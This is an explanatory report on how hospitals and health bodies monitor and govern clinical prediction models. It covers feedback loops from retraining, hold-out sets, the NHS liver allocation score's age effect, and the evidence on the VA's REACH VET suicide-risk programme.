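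*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), tested how much damage this might do. One of the researchers was Karandeep Singh, who chaired Michigan's committee. They simulated the use of models on the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. When a model correctly predicted deaths, they changed a share of them to survivals, as if staff had heeded the warnings and saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

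In one simulation, a model's warnings saved only one in 20 of the patients it had predicted would die. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, one retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, from 44% to 27%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

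One model could also distort the data for another. If a hospital had already used a model to prevent kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because some of the deaths that follow kidney injury no longer happened. A board that reviews each tool separately would have no reason to link that loss to the first model.

The size of these losses is open to question. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell by 20% when the warnings saved one patient in 20, and by 31% when they saved one in two. A tenfold increase in benefit increased the loss by only about half. The researchers also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model classified as safe, and they changed 1% of those patients' outcomes from survival to death. This change may account for part of the loss, even where the warnings saved few people.

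Retraining does not always backfire. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which updating models for kidney injury could improve their performance. The danger is greatest when a tool prevents many of the outcomes it predicts, so it is lowest when staff rarely act on the predictions or the treatment has little effect.

Vaid and colleagues tried two methods to restore performance: adding a marker for patients whose care a prediction had changed, and leaving those patients out of the training data. Both helped somewhat, but neither fully restored performance. Both require knowing who those patients are, and Vaid told Eskenazi, in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, that health systems should promptly start tracking them.

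### When a harmful model looks accurate

Good performance figures can mislead a board as badly as poor ones. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

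In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived at least six months when everyone received radiotherapy. Under the new policy, the figures are 60% and 20%. The model's AUC rises because the policy has shortened the lives of patients who already had the worse outlook, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news therefore depends on how the hospital uses the model and which patients it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out each case for a simplified setting.

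| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the bottom row. The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Few wards meet these assumptions, so a board shouldn't decide whether to keep or remove a tool by looking up its case in the table. The table does show that a rise in AUC isn't always an improvement.

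A related theorem concerns calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. In the same setting, a model that was well calibrated on past patients and stays well calibrated in use has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the change could not help. Ngwu lists a material loss of calibration among the triggers for review, so a tool could trigger a review by preventing many of the outcomes it predicts.

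Retraining can make a harmful policy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO and they die, so the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital will have no records of such patients benefiting from it.

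### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to measure a tool's effect is to compare similar patients with and without it. A hospital can choose some patients at random and compute their scores without showing the scores to staff. Statisticians call these patients a hold-out set.

In the example of 1,000 patients, about 10% of those without alerts would deteriorate, against 6% of the rest, and the difference is the tool's benefit. The records of the patients without alerts would also show the true positive predictive value of 40%, and the hospital could safely retrain the model on them. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the hospital would need more patients, roughly 500 without alerts and 2,000 with them. About 20 of the 500 would deteriorate who might have been spared with alerts, compared with 100 of the 2,500 if the hospital removed the tool.

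*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines how large the hold-out group should be. If it is too small, the retrained model will be inaccurate for everybody, and if it is too large, too many people go without the score. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen hold-out grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A population eight times as large would have at most about four times the total cost, and so at most about half the cost per patient. The cost per patient does not shrink like this with a method that leaves a lasting error in the scores.

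Their example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would decide whether to give the held-out women aspirin by following ordinary good practice, without the score. Some of those women would probably develop pre-eclampsia as a result.

The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that a doctor ought to use a useful score for the patient in front of her, and withholding it makes that patient worse off for the benefit of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this conflict exists, but reply that without a hold-out the scores gradually become wrong for everyone, and the people most at risk may then miss treatment. Doctors still examine held-out patients as usual, and those patients can have any treatment their doctor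 recommends. But the researchers think a hold-out may be unjustifiable, even with consent, where going without a score could lead to serious harm.

Relying on consent is difficult because volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may fit everyone else badly. Sedated or confused patients also cannot volunteer at all. The hospital could instead withhold the score from whole wards or sites chosen at random. Patients in the same place would then receive the same care, but care would vary between places.

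The reply is convincing when a board does not know whether its tool helps, but weak when good trials have already shown that the tool saves lives. Boards usually do not know, because so few tools have been tested on patient outcomes. The objection also applies more strongly to removal, which withholds alerts from every patient, usually without asking them, and leaves no comparison group for measuring the effect. A board willing to pause a tool for everyone therefore has little reason to reject a hold-out as too risky.

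Randomising wards or clinicians avoids choosing between patients on the same ward, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best test of whether a model is safe. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes staggering when clinicians start and stop using a tool, so a hospital could learn the effects of withdrawing it as well as adopting it. This design is harder if clinicians influence one another or compete for the same beds, and whole sites may then have to take turns.

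### Causal estimates, outcomes and patients' reports

A hospital that cannot withhold alerts may try to estimate what would have happened without them. The method, called prediction under intervention, estimates each patient's risk with and without treatment. An analyst might look at flagged patients whom staff did not treat and count how many deteriorated. But if staff left them untreated because they looked well, the estimated risk without treatment would be too low.

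van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) show how easily such comparisons go wrong in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. A New Zealand model puts the five-year cardiovascular risk of a certain 75-year-old smoker at 15% if she takes blood pressure tablets and 11% if she doesn't. Stopping the tablets would not make her safer. People on the tablets tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. A causal estimate has to correct for every such difference, so the hospital needs detailed records of who received treatment and why. Chislett and colleagues say that most UK health care settings lack the digital systems to record this.

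*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a newer statistical test that gives only a yes-or-no answer to whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital can repeat the test as conditions change, but after a "yes", a board would still have to find out whether patients were better or worse off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews other newer tests, including one that tries to separate drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes.

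Counting deaths, readmissions or deteriorations directly is simpler. In the example, deteriorations fall from 100 to 60 while the accuracy figures get worse, and a board that saw both would hesitate before removing the tool. A before-and-after count can mislead when something else changes at the same time, as workload did at the Polish colonoscopy centres. Linking predictions to later outcomes also takes staff and money, which IHI says most health systems lack. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance.

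An easier check is to record how often staff act on the alerts. If they ignored nearly all of them, the board can rule out successful treatment as the explanation for a fall in accuracy. If they acted on most of them, Balcarcel and colleagues argue, apparently poor performance could be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely. But the poor performance could equally mean that staff are responding to false alarms, so the board would still need to look at outcomes.

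Patients can report problems that these figures leave out, such as a frightening test that turned out to be unnecessary, or a doctor who stopped listening once the score was low. Agyei's proposed framework includes ways for patients to receive information and seek redress. Reports are easy to collect, but they come mostly from people who are well enough to complain and who know that a tool was involved. Patients whom the cost-based score kept out of the care programme would have had to know that the score existed to complain about it.

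## The NHS algorithm that offers donor livers

When someone in the UK dies of a brain injury and donates their liver, the National Liver Offering Scheme determines which adult on the waiting list is offered it, once a few groups with special priority have been considered. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the scheme on 20 March 2018 to replace regional systems that ranked patients by how ill they were. The new ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score, calculated with a statistical model made up of regression formulas fitted to past patients' records.

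NHS Blood and Transplant always needs some rule for choosing who gets a liver, so it can't turn off its algorithm and go back to ordinary care, as Michigan Medicine could with its sepsis alerts. Any change to the rule moves livers from some patients to others. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2024/25 annual report counts 781 people on the waiting list. BBC News' 2023 article *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that 69 people died in one year before they could get a liver.

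### How the score works

For each donor liver, a computer predicts how many days of the next five years each eligible patient would be alive with that liver, and how many without a transplant. The patient's score is the first number minus the second. The formulas use 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

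The model calculates the expected days by adding up the patient's chance of being alive at each point in the five years. Here is a simplified calculation for an invented patient.

| Year | Chance of being alive with the liver | Chance of being alive without a transplant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| 3 | 88% | 15% | 73 points |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 78 points |
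| 5 | 84% | 4% | 80 points |
| Total | 4.40 years | 1.17 years | 3.23 years |

The patient's score is 3.23 years, or about 1,180 days. Neither prediction can exceed five years (1,826 days), so if someone would live another 40 years after a transplant, the last 35 don't count towards their score.

Doctors at the transplant centre may refuse a liver that they think is unsuitable. But NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), allows them to accept it only for the patient named in the offer, even if they think another of their patients needs it more.

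Some livers go to patients by other routes. About half of donor livers come from people who died after their heart stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who gets those. These livers are about twice as likely as others to fail after transplant. Under the national scheme, one in ten of the livers that reach the adult list goes to patients with "variant syndromes", less common reasons for a transplant such as unbearable itching. For these patients, the scheme uses time spent waiting instead of predicted survival.

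### Need, utility and benefit

An explainer by the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, sets out three aims the NHS considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who will live longest after a transplant, and by benefit, those who will gain the most extra life from it. The three aims can put different people first, as with these three invented patients.

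| Patient | Expected years alive without a transplant, out of five | Expected years alive with one, out of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The liver goes to patient A under the need rule, B under the utility rule and C under the benefit rule. If C receives it, A, who has about ten weeks to live, has to wait for another liver.

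A working group began comparing the three options in November 2013. It was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from when a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. The British Liver Trust notes that most national schemes rank by need, which is easier to understand, and that benefit is the hardest of the three to check.

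### Why younger patients score lower

In 2024, researchers tested how a patient's age affects the score. They calculated scores by combining representative synthetic data with the ages and blood results of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list.

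| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| First prediction minus the second | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

UKELD is a simpler measure of severity that the NHS used before 2018, based on a few blood tests. Both age groups were equally ill by this measure, yet the older patients' scores from the algorithm were nearly twice as high. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095. (The last two rows differ slightly because the median of many differences is not the difference between two medians.)

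The prediction of survival without a transplant accounts for 598 days of the 624-day gap. The prediction of survival with a transplant contributes only 26, because most patients of any age survive for most of the five years after a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, although the scheme's designers chose to prioritise benefit over need.

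The five-year limit leaves out the later years that a young patient would gain. In a hypothetical example, 85% of older patients and 85% of younger patients are alive five years after a transplant. Over the next 15 years, the older survivors live another eight years on average, four of them in years six to ten. The younger survivors live another 13 years on average, 4.7 of them in years six to ten. Without a transplant, none of the older patients survives past year five. One in five of the younger patients does, and these survivors live another three years on average, two of them in years six to ten.

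| Period counted | Average gain, older patients | Average gain, younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (from the study's medians) | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 years (hypothetical) | 7.1 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 years (hypothetical) | 10.5 years | 12.4 years |

On these assumptions, the younger group does better over 20 years but still does worse over ten. Extending the limit modestly might therefore do little for younger patients.

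The algorithm uses five-year survival as a stand-in for lifetime benefit, much as the American care programme used cost as a stand-in for illness. The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. In 2015, three years before launch, a patient group objected through official channels that the limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the developers kept the limit, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how large its effect was.

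The Edinburgh figures are modelled scores from one transplant unit, but actual waiting times point the same way. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the difference had grown to 156 days. (The BBC's headline has young people waiting four times longer, but it was the gap between the age groups that had roughly quadrupled.)

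In the Edinburgh study, many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, before a liver offer became likely. Some older patients could reach that point with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, which the study suggests is slightly overstated.

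### The case for the scheme

Older people with liver failure tend to die sooner, and a rule that ignored this might let more of them die on the waiting list. Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths among people waiting. The Edinburgh study criticises the score but acknowledges that short-term deaths on the list fell after the score was introduced and that death rates evened out across age groups.

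A younger patient who misses one liver may still be offered another. The score compares having this liver with never having a transplant, but a patient with more than two years to live has a good chance of a later offer. Waiting may harm her health and reduce her working years more than it shortens her life, but the score doesn't count health or working years. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, argues that waiting is also dangerous because younger patients deteriorate on the list. This makes a transplant less likely to succeed, and some die before they get one.

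NHS Blood and Transplant's latest monitoring report, the *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), supports the claim about deaths less strongly than the earlier research did. It counts adults who died on the waiting list or left it because their condition had worsened.

| | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Died or removed within one year of joining | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
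| Died or removed within two years of joining | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

Each range covers patients who joined in different years. The best years were clearly better than those before 2018, but the worst were as bad or slightly worse. COVID-19 disrupted some of those years, and the number of donors varies. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. This is reassuring because a scheme that favours sicker patients could have led to more failed operations.

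Even in the good years, the score may not have caused the improvement, because the NHS began sharing livers nationally on the same day it introduced the score. National sharing alone would help very sick patients in regions with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old system but suspect that the gain comes from national sharing or better measurement of need. If they are right, the NHS could drop the five-year benefit calculation and keep most of the gain.

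### Retraining and a pause

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score several times. During the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through it. The scheme has separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of past patients. As a result, adding cancer to a patient's record increased their predicted survival without a transplant. Defenders of the score replied in *The Lancet* that younger cancer patients tend to have more stable livers, and that cancer often returns after an early transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant nevertheless retrained the model. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after launch, but the age gap remained.

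The next change was smaller and quicker. The retrained formulas for patients without cancer included a weight for whether the patient was in hospital. NHS Blood and Transplant set that weight to zero on 23 May 2023, after the monitoring committee and a core group of advisers had discussed it. The summary of the monitoring report gives no reason, although removing a statistically significant factor must have moved some patients up the list and others down.

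On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates, and staff removed it eight days later.

NHS Blood and Transplant has also paused the scheme. On 27 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, its medical team and the chair of its Liver Advisory Group agreed that centres could consider a donated liver for any suitable patient, whether or not the score had named them. Named offers resumed on 9 July. The end of this pause is on record, unlike the end of Michigan Medicine's pause that spring. Surgeons performed 140 planned adult transplants during the NHS pause. These would have made a poor comparison between doctors' choices and the score's, because they were so few and took place during a pandemic.

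### Who decides

NHS Blood and Transplant both develops and deploys the algorithm, so no outside company shares the responsibility. Sources differ on who inside the organisation makes the decision. Narayanan and colleagues say the Liver Advisory Group has the power to make changes. According to the allocation policy, this group wrote the rules, but a separate clinical audit and risk group approves them. The British Liver Trust says the medical director and senior management team make the final decisions.

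The Liver Advisory Group meets at least twice a year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* give it an advisory role and make it responsible for monitoring whether patients have equal access to transplants. Under these terms, each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, as does a representative for children, but no patient has a vote. In 2019, a strategy paper for the group warned that the new scheme "may disadvantage selected cohorts of patients".

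Every organ advisory group has since gained patient partners and cannot hold a valid meeting without them, according to the medical director's December 2025 newsletter, *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). The newsletter doesn't say whether these partners can vote.

A committee of liver doctors monitors the scheme's results, and a review committee spent much of 2025 considering whether to keep it. Some of the same people have held more than one role in this process. Derek Manas, the medical director who received the review, told the Infected Blood Inquiry, a public inquiry into contaminated blood products, that he had served on the committee that designed the liver scheme. Manas thanks Doug Thorburn and the review committee for completing its work. Thorburn was already chairing the Liver Advisory Group in 2021, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Minutes of the Twelveth Meeting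 of the Liver Patient Groups and OTDT* (2021).

A designer is badly placed to judge his own design, though this is hard to avoid in a country with seven liver transplant centres, and the review did criticise the scheme. By contrast, Ian Rowe, who is to lead the changes with Lisa Mumford, appears to be the I. A. Rowe who co-wrote the Edinburgh study.

A patient could see almost none of this chain. Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the list in July 2021, moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, and was still waiting at 31. As Narayanan and colleagues recount from the *Financial Times* investigation, she discovered by accident that the score existed, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She found an online calculator built by a surgeon who had studied the score, and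 used it to see how age affected the result. She learned that her doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal.

### The 2025 review

In April 2025, seven patient organisations sent the review committee a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which 103 people signed in a week. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer reviewed and explained, to reconsider the weight given to age, and to take account of patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient, who received a liver at 27, said they had made a plan to end their life if things got worse.

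The committee's draft recommendations went a long way towards meeting these requests. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply of 29 September 2025, refers to them by number. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties to forties. Its reply concerns draft version 11.2, so the final wording may differ. The draft recommended:

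- No longer using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Adding quality of life and further clinical factors to a score based on need.
- Introducing an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority.
- Providing a tool with which patients and others can calculate a score.

The second recommendation seems to replace benefit with need as the scheme's main aim. The effect on younger patients would depend on how the NHS measures need. If it had ranked patients by UKELD alone, the two age groups in Edinburgh would have ranked much the same, since their median scores were equal. A ranking by predicted risk of death, with age still in the formula, would look much like the present one.

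Considering quality of life can also help or harm disabled patients. Narayanan and colleagues warn that weighting future years of life by their quality gives disabled people lower priority. The charities, by contrast, want poor quality of life on the waiting list to raise a patient's priority. The review acknowledges that no validated tool exists to measure quality of life in this setting, and a score that relied on patients' own reports would give desperate people a reason to exaggerate.

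The right of appeal would help patients who are on the list but keep being passed over. The UK's existing national appeals panel is only for patients who fall outside the criteria for joining the list. As PSC Support points out, patients would also need to be able to see and understand their score in order to appeal.

PSC Support's sharpest complaint is that changes the Liver Advisory Group and its working groups had already agreed had, according to the review, still not been made after more than five years. It calls this "deeply concerning" and wants the changes made before or alongside the redesign. It also wants local centres to keep allocating livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors have used these to help patients whom the score disadvantages. This informal way around the score is riskier for patients, because these livers are more likely to fail.

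Manas announced in December 2025 that the review was complete and implementation would follow. NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have published a date for introducing a new score since then. Patients on the list in late 2026 therefore know that a review found fault with how the NHS ranks them, but not when the ranking will change.

### Equality law and judicial review

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits service providers and public bodies from treating an adult less favourably because of age unless they can show that the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act allows no such general defence for direct discrimination because of race or sex.

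Because age is an input to the score, a younger patient could plausibly argue that the scheme directly discriminates against her. Preventing deaths is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the scheme is a proportionate way to achieve it. NHS Blood and Transplant could point to the fall in deaths and to the difficulty of helping one group without harming another. The patient could reply that the American and Eurotransplant systems do not prioritise by age, and that a shortage of long-term data is a weaker excuse now than it was in 2018. She would normally have six months to bring a claim in a county court, or a sheriff court in Scotland, and the court could award compensation.

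Section 149 of the Act adds the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they make decisions. The duty governs how a body decides, so a body can breach it even if the resulting policy is justifiable. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found a breach because the police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and it did not have to find that the software was biased.

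That ruling matters here because the score has a known age effect. If NHS Blood and Transplant could not show that it had considered the 2015 warning when it launched the scheme, or the age gap when it retrained the model in 2022, it would be open to the same criticism. The 2025 review is evidence that it has since considered the problem, but it would find it harder to explain leaving agreed changes undone for years.

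Patients can enforce the duty through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. The body must tell the court candidly how it reached its decision, which makes judicial review a stronger form of accountability than a newsletter or a consultation. If the challenge succeeds, the judge usually cancels the decision and has the body make it again, but will not rewrite the score or allocate a liver to anyone.

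In England and Wales, the claimant must also act promptly, and within three months of when the grounds first arose. If someone learns of the score by accident, the obvious decision to challenge may be years old. They would then have to argue that the breach is continuing or find a newer decision to challenge.

No court appears to have ruled on the liver scheme under the Equality Act or in a judicial review, though a claim that settled early might have left no public record. Patients have put their case mainly through charities, journalists and the review.

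Such pressure has changed how the NHS allocates hearts. On 2 December 2026, after criticism from doctors, families and MPs, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children would get priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that these children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, and that the change should increase child heart transplants by a third. Giving one group priority is simpler than redesigning a statistical model, but it means some adults will now wait longer for a heart.

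## The Veterans Affairs suicide risk model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, which serves about nine million veterans. Since early 2017, it has used a statistical model every month to estimate each patient's risk of suicide, and its staff contact the patients with the highest estimated risk to offer more help. VA calls the programme REACH VET, short for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health – Veterans Enhanced Treatment.

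VA developed the model with outside scientists and uses it in its own hospitals, so it is both developer and deployer. Because the model's list of high-risk patients has a fixed length, retraining that adds one veteran removes another, much as a change to the liver score moves patients up and down the transplant waiting list.

### How the model chooses patients

The original model is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the first Epic Sepsis Model. It uses 61 variables to estimate a patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. The variables cover past suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression, prescriptions, emergency visits, age and marital status. An earlier version had 381. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor, shortened the list because extra variables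 improve a prediction only up to a point.

VA scores everyone who has used its care in the past two years, about 6.3 million people in 2018. It then ranks the patients at each of 141 facilities and flags the top 0.1%, which comes to about 45 people at an average facility. Because the cut-off is a rank within each facility, a flagged veteran at one facility may be at lower risk than an unflagged veteran at another.

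A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard and notifies a clinician for each patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, considers changes such as closer monitoring or a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call), and contacts the veteran. Both staff members record what they did. The model is used only to select patients for review, and the clinician and the veteran decide on treatment.

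The case for searching records is that asking patients misses many of those at risk. In the slides *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, VA's John McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. His slides and VA's 2021 evaluation also show how long it took before staff reliably followed up on the model's flags.

| Share of flagged patients | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
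|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff succeeded in making contact | 32% | 61% | about 88% |

Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond.

### Fewer recorded suicide attempts

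Whether the programme works is hard to tell because the model picks people at a particularly bad time in their lives, and many would have fewer crises over the next six months even if nobody called them. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide* with a triple-differences design, which uses three comparisons at once.

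The study covered 173,313 people. It compared each patient's six months after entering the top 0.1% with the six months before, then subtracted the change among patients in the next 0.2%, who did not get the programme. It also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to see how far the two groups would have diverged without it. The figures for the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt were as follows:

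| Change from six months before to six months after | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The gap grew by 2 percentage points once the programme began, which is the unadjusted estimate of its effect. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6), the reduction that VA officials usually cite. This increase is surprising, because the groups' average ages were within about three years of each other and all the groups were about 93% male. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests. The groups had also been diverging slightly before anyone was flagged, even with the triple comparison.

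The results could also be biased in the other direction, because staff who pay closer attention to a patient may record suicide attempts they would otherwise have missed, making the programme look less effective than it was.

Flagged patients also had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people than expected, and their chance of getting a new safety plan rose by 8 percentage points. They completed slightly more appointments and spent slightly fewer days in emergency departments.

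### No measured effect on deaths

The same evaluation found no significant effect on deaths by suicide in the six months after patients entered each group. This result covers only patients whose cause of death was available.

| Deaths by suicide within six months | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) |
| During the programme | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) |

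If the programme had prevented one suicide in ten, it would have saved about nine of these flagged patients over 16 months. Chance variation can easily mask a difference that small. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction, but they had about 150,000.

Three of the VA analysts who had worked on the first evaluation repeated the test with more patients and a longer follow-up in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025). They again found no significant association between the programme and suicide deaths at 6, 12 or 24 months. At 24 months, the estimated risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher, so the programme may have a worthwhile benefit or none. The analysts would have needed about 1.4 million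 patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

They suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods, since those who die by suicide tend to be older and physically sicker than those who survive an attempt, and are more often male. This would explain how attempts could fall without deaths falling too, though nobody has tested it.

The published research supports only a claim about suicide attempts, but some public claims have gone further. David Shulkin, who led VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had later shown it was saving veterans' lives.

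The evaluators also had a stake in the results. McCarthy led the 2015 study on which VA based the model, and all three people who wrote the 2025 paper worked for VA. To their credit, they still published two unwelcome findings about deaths. VA classified the first evaluation as operations rather than research, so the evaluation did not require approval from a research ethics board or patients' consent.

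### Most suicides happen outside the flagged group

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the original model's scores for five months of 2018 and counted outcomes over the following 30 days.

| Average month | All patients (6.28 million) | Flagged patients (6,276) | Share of cases outside the flagged group |
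|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 98.1% |
| Suicide attempts or deaths | 2,236 | 325 | 85.5% |

Flagged patients were 19 times as likely to die by suicide as everyone else, yet only about one in 1,850 did so within the month, a positive predictive value of 0.054%. This low value is partly due to the rarity of suicide. Even a perfect model could not have exceeded about 2.8%, because there were only about 180 deaths for some 6,300 places on the list. The low sensitivity is a more serious limit, because the programme can't help patients it doesn't reach, and the model flagged only about 2% of those who died by suicide.

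These figures may also help explain the evaluations. The flagged group included about one in seven of the patients who attempted or died by suicide, but only about one in 50 of those who died, so a programme aimed at this group had a much better chance of reducing attempts than deaths. Staff were already acting on the flags in 2018, which may have lowered the model's measured accuracy. Harris and colleagues think the reduction was small because the programme had shown no effect on deaths.

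VA had reason to expect this. When Kessler and his co-workers refined the model in 2017, they reported a sensitivity of 2.2%. According to the 2015 study, substantially reducing suicides would require reaching far more people, such as the 5% of patients who accounted for 24% of suicides over a year. That 5% would be more than 300,000 patients, and VA would need many more clinicians to call them all.

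*Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk* (Levis, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,810 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Only 9.4% had ranked in the model's top 1% for risk, a group ten times as large as the one VA contacts. The share was 10% among White patients who died, 6% among Black patients and under 2% among those aged 75 or over. Patients with lower scores also had more gaps in their records. The model has less data on veterans who avoid VA's mental health services, even when they are in great danger.

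Kessler now thinks VA could spend the same money better. He told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalized patients, would find three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide. He is researching that approach himself, so he isn't neutral, but his proposal illustrates that a board can change which patients a model covers as well as how it calculates risk.

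### The criticism that preceded retraining

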